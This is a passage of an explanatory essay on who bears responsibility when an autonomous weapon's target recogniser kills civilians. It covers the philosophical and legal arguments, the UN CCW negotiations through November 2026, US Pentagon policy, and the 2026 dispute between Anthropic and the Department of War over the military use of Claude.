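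5. Nobody is responsible, so it is wrong to use the weapon.

Sparrow defends the first step as the least that people owe their enemies. He argues that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them like vermin, and that their relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He allows for occasional accidents with no culprit, but objects to weapons, such as anti-personnel mines, that typically leave nobody to hold responsible.

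The third step is the weakest. Sparrow accepts that if "autonomous" means only that nobody can reliably predict what a weapon will do, the weapon is like long-range artillery. An officer who orders a barrage accepts the risk that some shells will land in the wrong place, and is responsible for the people they kill. Sparrow thinks autonomy must involve more than unpredictability, because armies expect smart weapons to hit the right target more reliably than artillery does. He says that what else it involves must remain "somewhat mysterious".

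The recogniser had no ends of its own, and none are needed to explain the attack on the lorry. It therefore belongs with artillery, where Sparrow himself put the autonomous weapons of 2007. He and the American delegation disagree less than they seem to, because the delegation denies that weapons are agents, and Sparrow's responsibility gap arises only if they partly are.

He compares his imagined weapons to child soldiers, who make real decisions but do not understand them well enough to be fully responsible. The adults who send them into battle do not control what they do there. But the comparison also suggests a reply. Recruiting children under 15 is itself a war crime, so the recruiter is guilty of that crime whatever the children do next. In the same way, people might hold an officer responsible for sending out an uncontrollable weapon without claiming that the officer chose its targets.

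### Whether blame requires foresight of the particular output

Matthias and Sparrow both assume that people are to blame for a machine's action only if they could control or foresee that action. Blame does not usually require this. Someone who releases a hungry tiger in a market cannot control it or know whom it will bite. Most people would still blame that person, because it was easy to foresee that the tiger would hurt somebody. They would do so even though the tiger, unlike the recogniser, has a will of its own.

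Scherer (2016) explains in *Who's to Blame (Part 5)* that American courts used to reject claims for injuries the defendant could not have foreseen. Courts in many states, perhaps most, have since dropped that test when deciding whether the defendant legally caused an injury, and now ask more generally whether the defendant created or increased the risk of it.

Matthias argues that known risks don't tell us who is responsible for an error, because even if 97% of lifts work almost perfectly, this is no guarantee against errors. But people who take risks never have a guarantee either way, and we blame them if the risk was unreasonable. Suppose the army expects its drones to examine 5,000 vehicles during a campaign. The tests could not rule out a failure rate just under 0.1%, which would mean about five mistakes. The commander could therefore foresee that a drone might attack a civilian vehicle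 by mistake, though not that it would attack this lorry because of the dust.

Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly we describe it. "Something might go wrong" is true of every weapon, so it would make people responsible for any harm the weapon causes. "The recogniser will mistake a lorry for a tank in a dusty field" is so narrow that nobody could have foreseen it. "The recogniser will mistake civilian vehicles for military ones" is a sensible middle, because it is the most obvious risk of a target recogniser and the one the tests were meant to measure. It is harder to say which kinds of harm people should expect from more general systems. Before 2025, few developers would have expected that training a model on insecure code could make it give harmful advice about other subjects. Now that researchers have published this result, a developer who ignores it has less of an excuse.

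Foreseeing a risk is also not enough for blame. A surgeon knows that a few patients in every thousand will die during a certain operation, but does no wrong by operating carefully on people who need it. The tiger case is easy because nobody has a good reason to release one in a market. An army may have a good reason to use a drone, especially if the alternative is artillery that would kill more civilians. Blame for the lorry then depends on whether the commander had a safer option and on how hard it would have been to photograph lorries in different places. If everybody took reasonable care, nobody may be to blame, as when a well-made shell goes astray. A gap remains, but it is smaller than Matthias and Sparrow claim, and older weapons have it too.

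*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt 2023), which Conroy published under her earlier name, suggests how commanders could take such risks knowingly. Devitt holds that people are blameworthy only if they acted freely, had the knowledge and ability to decide, and could reasonably foresee the consequences. During a fast attack, commanders may not have time to meet these conditions. She therefore proposes "advance control directives", modelled on the documents in which patients state how they want to be treated if they can no longer decide. Commanders would first work with a weapon in simulations that slow down fast decisions and speed up slow ones, and then specify what it may do. A directive would record which risks a commander had accepted. It would have saved the people in the lorry only if somebody had thought to include dust in the simulation. Devitt also leaves open whether autonomous systems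 can be predictable enough to meet legal and ethical concerns.

### How the law would treat the lorry

A person can help cause an unlawful attack without being guilty of a crime. Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains that a programmer or commander is guilty only if they also acted with intent, knowledge or recklessness. Other kinds of legal responsibility have different requirements.

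| Standard | What someone has to prove | A version of the case that would meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The person meant to attack civilians, or knew that it would happen in the ordinary course of events | An engineer labels lorries as tanks so that the drone will attack them |
| Recklessness | The person knew of a serious, unjustified risk and took it | A commander learns that the recogniser confuses lorries with tanks in dust, and sends it to a dusty area full of traffic |
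| Negligence | A reasonable person would have noticed the risk and guarded against it | The engineers never check whether the tank and lorry photographs have different backgrounds |
| Command responsibility | A superior knew, or had reason to know, of a subordinate's crime and failed to prevent or punish it | An operator deliberately lets the drone attack lorries, and the commander ignores the reports |
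| State responsibility | Conduct that counts as the state's own breached one of its obligations | The army attacks without taking feasible steps to verify its targets |

War crimes generally require intent or recklessness. International tribunals have often accepted recklessness, but not ordinary negligence. The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge, which many lawyers read as excluding recklessness.

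The programmers did not intend to attack civilians and did not know about the dust, so a prosecutor could not prove intent or recklessness. They may have been negligent, since shortcuts of this kind are well known and comparing the backgrounds of two sets of photographs takes little work. Negligence might support a civil claim against their employer, but in American courts a contractor can often avoid liability for a faulty design if it built the equipment to detailed specifications that the government approved. Human Rights Watch (2015), a campaigning organisation, concluded that neither criminal nor civil law guarantees adequate accountability for the people involved in using fully autonomous weapons.

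The legal scholar Tim McFarland argues that programming a weapon moves decisions that the law of war regulates from soldiers to developers. A soldier who sees a vehicle in a field has to decide whether it is a military target. With the drone, someone made part of that decision in advance, perhaps years earlier, by setting the cut-off at 0.5. If the recogniser's scores are accurate probabilities, this cut-off lets the drone fire when there is almost an even chance that the vehicle is civilian. Under a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. A soldier who fired with that much doubt would have to justify it, but whoever chose the cut-off may have thought of it as an engineering setting.

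McFarland and Tim McCormack pointed out in a 2014 article that developers may be hard to hold liable for war crimes, because an act is a war crime only if it is connected with an armed conflict, and developers often finish their work before the conflict begins. McFarland's argument applies better to the cut-off than to the weights, because a developer chose the cut-off of 0.5 and can give reasons for it, while nobody decided that dust should count in favour of an attack.

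The commander believed that the drone would attack tanks, and so did not intend to attack civilians. Schmitt's example of an indiscriminate attack would apply if the engineers had warned of the dust problem, but they had reported 3,000 successful tests. Knowing that any recogniser can fail is not normally enough for recklessness, because every weapon and soldier can fail too.

Command responsibility does not help a prosecutor either. It requires a crime by a subordinate, and an autonomous weapon cannot commit one because it cannot intend anything. The commander must also have had some warning. Scherer imagines an autonomous weapon that fires at a house in Sana'a and kills ten civilians because it learned in an earlier conflict to associate houses of that type with snipers. Local soldiers would have known that glare from a glass building made the house a poor position for a sniper. The lieutenant,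 the major and the general in command had all used the same model before without trouble, and Scherer doubts that any of them had information that should have warned them of this attack.

He argues that to have such information, soldiers would need to know what their particular weapon had learned, as well as how the model works in general. The frozen recogniser is simpler in this respect, because every drone with the same weights will make the same mistake when it receives the same image, so a report about one drone applies to the whole fleet. If a commander reads about the six deaths and sends the same drones over the same fields the next day, a prosecutor has a much stronger case for recklessness. The legal gap is therefore widest for the first attack, provided that somebody investigates it and the findings reach the people in command in time, unlike those about the Patriot's clock, which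 reached the crew at Dhahran too late.

Some lawyers would close the gap by making it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon negligently. Others object that lethal mistakes are so common in war that applying this standard to all weapons would make nearly every commander a criminal. If courts applied it only to autonomous weapons, an officer could go to prison for a careless drone attack but not for an equally careless artillery strike.

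**The operator.** If the operator saw a lorry and let the attack go ahead, that could be a war crime. If the operator saw only a dusty blur labelled "tank", it was probably an honest mistake. Sparrow noticed this problem in fighter aircraft, where software sorts the radar data and shows the pilot icons for friends and enemies. A pilot who fires at the wrong icon has made the final decision, but relied on information that nobody in the cockpit could check. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the way blame can fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what the system did. An operator given a few seconds to cancel an attack can therefore be blamed for an error they had little chance of preventing.

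A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, even if nobody has identified a guilty individual. The families' government would have to prove that the attack breached an obligation, such as the duty to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military, but not that the attackers intended to kill civilians. The missing photographs of lorries might be good evidence of such a breach. If the army did take all feasible precautions, the outcome is uncertain, because lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake breaks the rule against attacking civilians.

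### What victims get when it was an accident

If the engineers and the commander took reasonable care, the attack on the lorry was what Marks calls an accident, an unexpected result not caused by carelessness or stupidity. His position therefore allows for deaths that are nobody's fault, although he holds that people are responsible for machines.

Matthias describes what usually happens after such accidents. A technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole during a sandstorm. Nobody blames the technician, and society bears the cost. Society spreads the cost of accidents in general through taxes and insurance, which is fair enough when the people who pay also benefit from the activity. But the families of the people in the lorry may belong to the enemy's population, gain nothing from the drone and have had no say in its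 use.

"Accident" also fits one attack better than a series of attacks. If an army accepts a failure rate that would mean about five mistakes in a campaign, it has chosen to risk all five, even though each may be an accident.

*War Torts* (Crootof, 2022) says that international law gives no individual remedy to civilians whose bodies or property are destroyed in war. If an attack was unlawful, the responsible state owes reparations, which generally go to another state. If the harm was lawful and unintended, nobody is liable, however many people died. Armies sometimes pay bereaved families as a gesture, but they don't have to.

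She proposes an international system of "war torts", under which states would have to pay for civilian harm even when the attack was lawful. In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which the victim can claim compensation, whether or not it is a crime. The system would suit weapons that use machine learning, because the families would not have to show that anybody could have foreseen the error, or explain how the weights produced it. It would also give the army a financial reason to photograph more lorries. The main difficulty is political, since the states that expect to use these weapons most would have to agree to pay. A rich state might also treat the payments as a routine cost of war.

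Compensation would not give the relatives the explanation Sparrow thinks they are owed. Political theorist Elke Schwarz develops a related idea in *The Ethics of Responsibility in a World of Military AI* (Ethics & International Affairs, September 2026). She traces "responsibility" to the Latin words for pledging something in return, and argues that it is a relation in which people answer to those affected by their actions and treat them as human beings. She thinks more than a decade of scholarship has not bridged the gap in a way that takes this relation seriously. Much of the work on "responsible AI" aims to make systems comply with the law, but a lawful attack can still be unethical.

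Schwarz's standard of responsibility is demanding, but people can meet it without having foreseen the particular error. An engineer could tell the families that the recogniser had come to treat dust as a sign of a tank. This would explain the output, but it would not be anybody's reason for killing their relatives. The commander could give a fuller answer by explaining what the tests had shown, why the drone seemed better than the alternatives, and what risk to civilians had seemed acceptable. The families might reject that answer, but it would come from a person who had decided to use the weapon, and they could dispute the reasons.

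### An objection to weapons that obey perfectly

The problem so far has been weapons doing things their designers did not want. In *Programmed to Obey*, Shany and Shereshevsky (2025) object to autonomous weapons even if the weapons follow the law more accurately than people do. They set responsibility aside and argue that people should keep the ability to intervene in each decision to attack.

The law of war permits soldiers to kill enemy combatants but does not oblige them to. George Orwell, fighting in the Spanish Civil War, saw an enemy soldier run along the top of a trench, half-dressed and holding up his trousers. Orwell could lawfully have shot him, but the man was "visibly a fellow-creature" and Orwell did not feel like shooting him. An autonomous weapon with orders to attack enemy soldiers would have fired. Shany and Shereshevsky argue that such weapons will systematically use all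 the force the law allows, and that people's freedom to use less is part of human dignity and helps to keep war humane.

They base the argument on freedom of choice rather than compassion because soldiers also feel anger and fear, which can lead them to kill unlawfully. A soldier may hold fire for a moral reason, on an impulse, or for no reason anyone can explain. What matters to them is that the outcome remains open until a person decides.

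Programmers could build in some restraint, for example by forbidding attacks on soldiers who are undressed or asleep. A weapon that could recognise such people would spare them every time, whereas many human soldiers would have shot the man Orwell spared. But a list of exceptions covers only situations that somebody thought of beforehand, and probably nobody would have listed the one Orwell faced. Randomness doesn't solve this problem either, because a language model that recommends firing in some runs and holding fire in others could spare a man only by chance.

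Much of modern warfare has already removed the chance to respond as Orwell did, because a gunner who shells a set of coordinates never sees the people he might spare. Shany and Shereshevsky acknowledge that it is not obvious how a soldier's decision differs from that of the people who programmed and deployed a weapon, particularly if the soldier relies on coordinates from a distant command centre. If autonomous weapons made fewer mistakes, keeping a person in charge of every attack would preserve the freedom to spare enemy soldiers, but more civilians would die. Shany and Shereshevsky say their argument raises the bar for justifying such weapons on practical grounds, although it does not establish how many lives that freedom is worth.

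Their objection is strongest against the weapon Marks wants engineers to build, one that does only what it was designed to do. Neither better testing nor a full account of the weights would answer it. They see an important difference between autonomous weapons and systems that only recommend targets, because a person who receives a recommendation can still refuse it. But that person needs time as well as permission. Officers who spend about 20 seconds on each name, as some Israeli officers said they did, can refuse to approve an attack but have little chance to find a reason to.

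## What states require of predictability

Governments have also had to decide how far they can trust a programmed weapon to do what people expect, and their drafts and directives show what they assume. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 member states that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. Its members act by consensus, so any of them can block a decision. Since 2017, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), made up of national delegations, has discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS).

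### The draft of December 2025

From 2024, the group's Dutch chair revised a draft between rounds of talks. The version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contained wording that delegations had provisionally accepted, on the understanding that nothing was final until they had agreed on everything. It covered any weapon that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, even if a person had set the target's parameters beforehand, for example by programming a drone to look for tanks.

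The draft would have prohibited the use of such a weapon if its effects in an attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires. If following a program were enough to make a weapon predictable, every weapon run by software would pass, and the rule would be unnecessary. Delegations treated predictability as a condition that a weapon might fail to meet, though that doesn't prove that any existing weapon fails it. States sometimes ban weapons before armies have deployed them widely, as they did with blinding lasers in 1995.

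Under another clause, states "should" ensure that the people responsible for using a weapon can adequately anticipate and control its effects, for example by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks. Coded rules can enforce most of these limits, but they would not have saved the six people in the lorry, just as the check on the drone's position and the time did not.

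The draft sets no numerical threshold for "adequately." An army whose tests rule out failure rates above 0.1% could not tell whether that was good enough, and two armies could apply the same clause with very different standards.

Under a separate clause of the draft, states and individuals remain responsible "for their decisions" about these weapons, because responsibility cannot be transferred to machines. This holds whether or not anyone foresaw the result, so the delegations did not base responsibility on predictability. The clause also does not make anyone guilty of a particular death. The commander answers for the decision to send the drone, which may have been reasonable, so the clause does not close the alleged responsibility gap.

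### Learning before use and learning during it

The December draft mentioned machine learning once, in a recommendation that states should ensure that the system cannot significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The recommendation was not a ban, and it concerned learning that happens while the weapon is in use.

Suppose a drone has orders to attack tanks within a ten-kilometre square until noon. If it learned during the flight to attack lorries as well, or to continue after noon, it would have modified its mission parameters. The clause is less clear for a drone whose weights change in flight so that its recogniser classifies more and more vehicles as tanks. Its list of permitted targets still contains only tanks, but it will attack a wider range of vehicles. Delegations would have to decide whether "mission parameters"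 covers the weights or only the settings a commander enters.

The army in the lorry example froze the recogniser's weights before the flight, so it complied with the clause on either reading. But the recogniser had learned months earlier to associate dust with tanks. Most of the surprises in the training experiments also came from behaviour that was fixed by the end of training but appeared only when researchers changed the conditions. A rule against learning in use ensures that the weapon deployed is the one engineers tested, but they may still not know what it learned in training.

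Other clauses addressed this indirectly. Under them, states should test weapons, including in realistic simulations of their use; review modifications that significantly affect how a system selects targets; and reduce unintended bias in data sets. A set of photographs in which every tank stands on dust has this kind of bias. But delegations were probably thinking about unfair treatment of groups of people at least as much as about vehicles and backgrounds, and an engineer could follow the bias clause conscientiously without comparing the ground in the photographs.

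### The words that delegations removed in September 2026

By July 2026 the group had a stronger draft. It required states to ensure that a weapon's functions for identifying, selecting and engaging targets were adequately predictable and reliable, according to the ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). The same paragraph of the draft called for traceability and explainability.

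This went beyond the rule about effects. A commander can keep a weapon's effects within bounds by sending it to an empty stretch of sea, even if nobody knows what its recogniser will do, but that would not satisfy a requirement that the recogniser itself be predictable. The two rules correspond roughly to the ICRC's two senses of predictability, knowledge of the outcome and knowledge of the process.

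At the group's final session in early September, American and Russian delegates made numerous changes to the draft over about 15 hours. They had the requirement that weapons work "predictably" and "reliably" removed, along with a reference to ethical considerations and a rule that a person review targets identified by AI before an attack. This account comes from The Washington Post, as summarised by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA in *Росія і США спільно саботують конвенцію щодо військового ШІ* (2026). The newspaper relied on three people familiar with the closed talks and on documents it had seen, according to NV's *U.S. and Russia remove ethical safeguards from draft U.N. agreement* (2026). Austria's delegate later confirmed part of the account in public, complaining that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had been removed.

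The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. The report seems to keep the prohibition on weapons whose effects nobody can anticipate. That prohibition was paragraph 32 of the July draft, and on the last evening Turkey's delegate still listed paragraph 32 among those worded as obligations, according to an automatic United Nations transcript. She also said that a paragraph on mission parameters did not rule out autonomous functions within parameters that a person had already authorised. According to another automatic transcript, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair presented the report the following week and said that its measures for reducing risk were based on a requirement that people can understand a weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances.

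The deletion shows that the United States and Russia would not accept an explicit international standard for predictability, even one as loose as "adequately". It is not a declaration by the two governments that these weapons are predictable anyway. The Pentagon's own rules require testing to establish whether a weapon works as expected. A government can want predictable weapons and still not want other governments, or a court, to judge whether its weapons are predictable enough.

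The adopted definition, in paragraph 25, covers any set of weapons and other technology "operating together" that can find, choose and fatally attack a target without an operator intervening. Earlier drafts had required the components to be functionally integrated. In EJIL:Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the lawyer Aurel Sari points out that in a network of sensors, computers and launchers, different parts may find the target, confirm it and attack it on different occasions. It may therefore not be possible to say in advance which combination will make up the weapon. This makes testing difficult, because a result applies only to the combination tested. If any of ten sensors could feed any of ten recognisers, and any of ten launchers could act on the output, the network would have 1,000 possible chains.

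The chair also recorded his understanding of how the definition treats targets. If the people planning an attack pick out a particular formation, they have chosen a specific group of targets. If they name only a class, such as tanks, and the system works out which objects to attack, the system still counts as autonomous. American officials had discussed much the same distinction seven years earlier.

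### American policy on commanders' intentions

In a 2018 working paper for the expert group, the United States described the key issue as ensuring that machines help to "effectuate" the intentions of commanders and operators. This standard uses the intention sense of "determined", since it compares what the machine does with what people wanted. The United States listed steps that armed forces have to take to meet it, such as engineering and testing weapons so that they function as anticipated, training the people who use them, and giving operators clear controls and displays. It did not assume that machines meet the standard just because people program them.

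A second American paper, in 2019, considered three situations. In one, autonomous functions help a weapon hit a specific target, or group of targets, that a person has already chosen. In another, software gives people information that they use to choose targets. The third is the hardest, because the weapon selects and engages targets that the operator had not specifically picked when activating it. An air defence system that shoots down incoming rockets works this way, because the crew switch it on before anyone has fired the rockets.

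In such a case, the commander intends to attack a type of target, and the weapon selects the individual targets. A weapon that uses radar can carry out the intention "destroy incoming rockets" fairly well, because few other objects move like rockets, although the Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles also fitted a Tornado aircraft coming in to land. "Destroy tanks" depends on a recogniser that may have learned to detect something other than tanks. The commander who sent out the drone intended to attack tanks, not a lorry, so the drone failed to carry out the commander's intention even though it followed its program exactly.

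Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an unintended engagement as the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not intend to attack, including excessive damage to bystanders. The stated aim of the directive, last reissued in January 2023, is to minimise the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to such engagements. The possible causes it lists include coding errors, jamming, decoys, human error and unanticipated situations on the battlefield. Under the policy, then, a weapon can fail because of a situation nobody expected, even if its code is correct.

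The directive requires realistic testing against adversaries who adapt, and new tests if a system's operating state changes, for instance through machine learning. A weapon must complete its attacks within the time and area that its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for further instructions. Senior officials must approve most kinds of autonomous weapon before development and again before use. The directive does not impose a general ban on weapons that choose their own targets. It calls for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", which a commander can exercise when deciding to launch the weapon, without reviewing each target.

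"Minimise" is also an easier standard to meet than "exclude". An officer can comply with the directive and still expect a few unintended engagements in a long campaign, as with any weapon.

This policy may soon change. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update it within 90 days, but the department had not published a new version by late September, as InternetUA reported. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) calls for updating the definitions rather than rewriting them.

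### What the Red Cross and other governments want

The ICRC has gone further than any of the drafts. Since 2021 it has recommended that states expressly rule out unpredictable autonomous weapons, meaning those designed or used in a way that people cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain their effects. Because this definition covers use as well as design, the same drone might be lawful over a naval battle and prohibited over a town.

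In August 2026 the ICRC urged states to keep the July draft as a baseline, including the paragraph on predictability that delegations removed a few weeks later. It also asked them to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and a rule restricting autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and radars. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which a weapon that targets people would not pose a significant risk of unlawful attacks, for example on wounded or surrendering soldiers.

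The second proposal accounts for the fact that a target's status can change over time. A civilian bus carrying troops in the morning may be a lawful target then, but carry only civilians in the afternoon. The bus may look the same to the camera both times, so a drone could identify it perfectly and still be wrong to attack it later. A tank remains a military object all day, so the restriction removes a source of error that better recognition could not. It would not have helped the people in the lorry, because the drone already had orders to attack only tanks and the recogniser mistook the lorry for one.

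Russia sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Its delegate said in September that existing law applies fully to weapons with AI and that autonomous weapons have big advantages that can reduce harm. He accepted that human control over them is important, but said each state should choose its own forms of control. That would let each state decide how predictable its weapons need to be.

China welcomed the September report and supports further development of rules, as long as states agree on them by consensus. In earlier papers it proposed banning a class of "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. They would have to be lethal, act without human intervention throughout their mission, be impossible to switch off, kill indiscriminately, and evolve by learning from their surroundings in ways that exceed human expectations. The last feature clearly acknowledges that a machine can surpass what its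 makers foresaw. But if a weapon must have all five features to be banned, the ban would cover very few weapons, and an army could keep a thoroughly unpredictable weapon by adding an off switch. Like the clause on real-time learning, China's criterion on learning concerns what a weapon learns after release, so it would not cover the recogniser's mistake about dust.

Many other states want a treaty. In September 2025 Brazil said on behalf of 42 countries that the draft was a sufficient basis for negotiations. A year later more than 70 countries held that view, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). Austria said in September 2026 that people must always remain in control of autonomous weapons, and that another round of discussion without negotiations would settle nothing. Turkey disagreed, saying that the group's work should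 not be a step towards binding rules and that "control" should not be taken to mean constant direct control by a person.

### The review conference of November 2026

The CCW's members met in Geneva in the week of 16 November for their Seventh Review Conference. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations on binding rules. According to Jurist, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

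The conference ended on 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. It gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" on lethal autonomous weapons. States chose to draft the instrument before deciding whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

States argued at length over the verb. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia objected to a proposal, made at about two in the morning, to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions had been removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, but news agencies reported the same outcome. The Associated Press story *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree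 to more talks* (2026), carried by ABC News, also describes an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 with no commitment to binding rules.

Swiss officials, whose ambassador presided over the talks, called the result a significant step forward, but the ICRC said it regretted that states had not agreed on a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate. The talks did not change the law on unpredictable weapons. IHL forbids indiscriminate attacks, including those whose effects an attacker cannot limit as the law requires, but no treaty sets a separate standard of predictability for autonomous weapons.

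### Anthropic and the US Department of War

The same question came up in a contract in early 2026. Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) on terms that ruled out using them for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted the right to use the models for all lawful purposes.

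Anthropic's argument about weapons was mainly about reliability. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote on 26 February that partly autonomous weapons were vital and that fully autonomous ones might prove critical to national defence, but that today's leading AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to run them. He said fully autonomous weapons could not be relied on to exercise the judgement of trained troops without safeguards that did not yet exist. He added that the company had offered to work with the department to improve their reliability, but the department had not accepted.

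The department replied that it did not want to use AI in weapons that operate without human involvement, and that mass surveillance of Americans was already illegal. It objected to a supplier having a say in military operations. In its view, the law and its own policies, including Directive 3000.09, determine what a weapon may do, and the armed forces are responsible for following them.

The two sides therefore disagreed openly about who should decide whether Claude could be trusted to run a weapon alone, but not about whether it could be. The department has a good argument that elected governments and their officers should set the standard because they answer for the use of force, and that a company cannot test a weapon in the conditions where soldiers will use it. Anthropic knows its models better than any customer, and a buyer who has never seen the training data may not know which failures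 to test for. The company also has an interest in protecting its reputation, and the department has an interest in keeping its options open.

Large language models often changed their advice when researchers repeated a prompt about a nuclear crisis, which supports Anthropic's narrow point about reliability. But many autonomous weapons use a small recognition model or a few coded rules instead, and Amodei's statement gives no reason to think that a missile that homes in on radar signals is unreliable.

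Anthropic's restriction also did not cover using Claude to help people choose targets. US forces used Claude to identify almost 1,000 targets in the first day of the war with Iran, according to The Washington Post's reporting in InternetUA. One person checking 1,000 targets in 24 hours would have about 86 seconds for each. A large staff could spend much longer on each target, but a rule that a person must be involved does not by itself guarantee that time.

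OpenAI reached its own agreement with the department at the end of February. The wording it published bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons wherever law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Since the directive allows some weapons to select targets by themselves, how much the agreement prohibits depends on a policy that the department can revise.

On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label that keeps a supplier out of defence contracts. Anthropic sued in two courts. In March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public stance. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a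 designation made under a separate law while it considered the case. As of April 2026, Anthropic was still shut out of defence contracts but could work with other agencies. Both cases concerned the limits of the government's powers, and neither court ruled on whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon.
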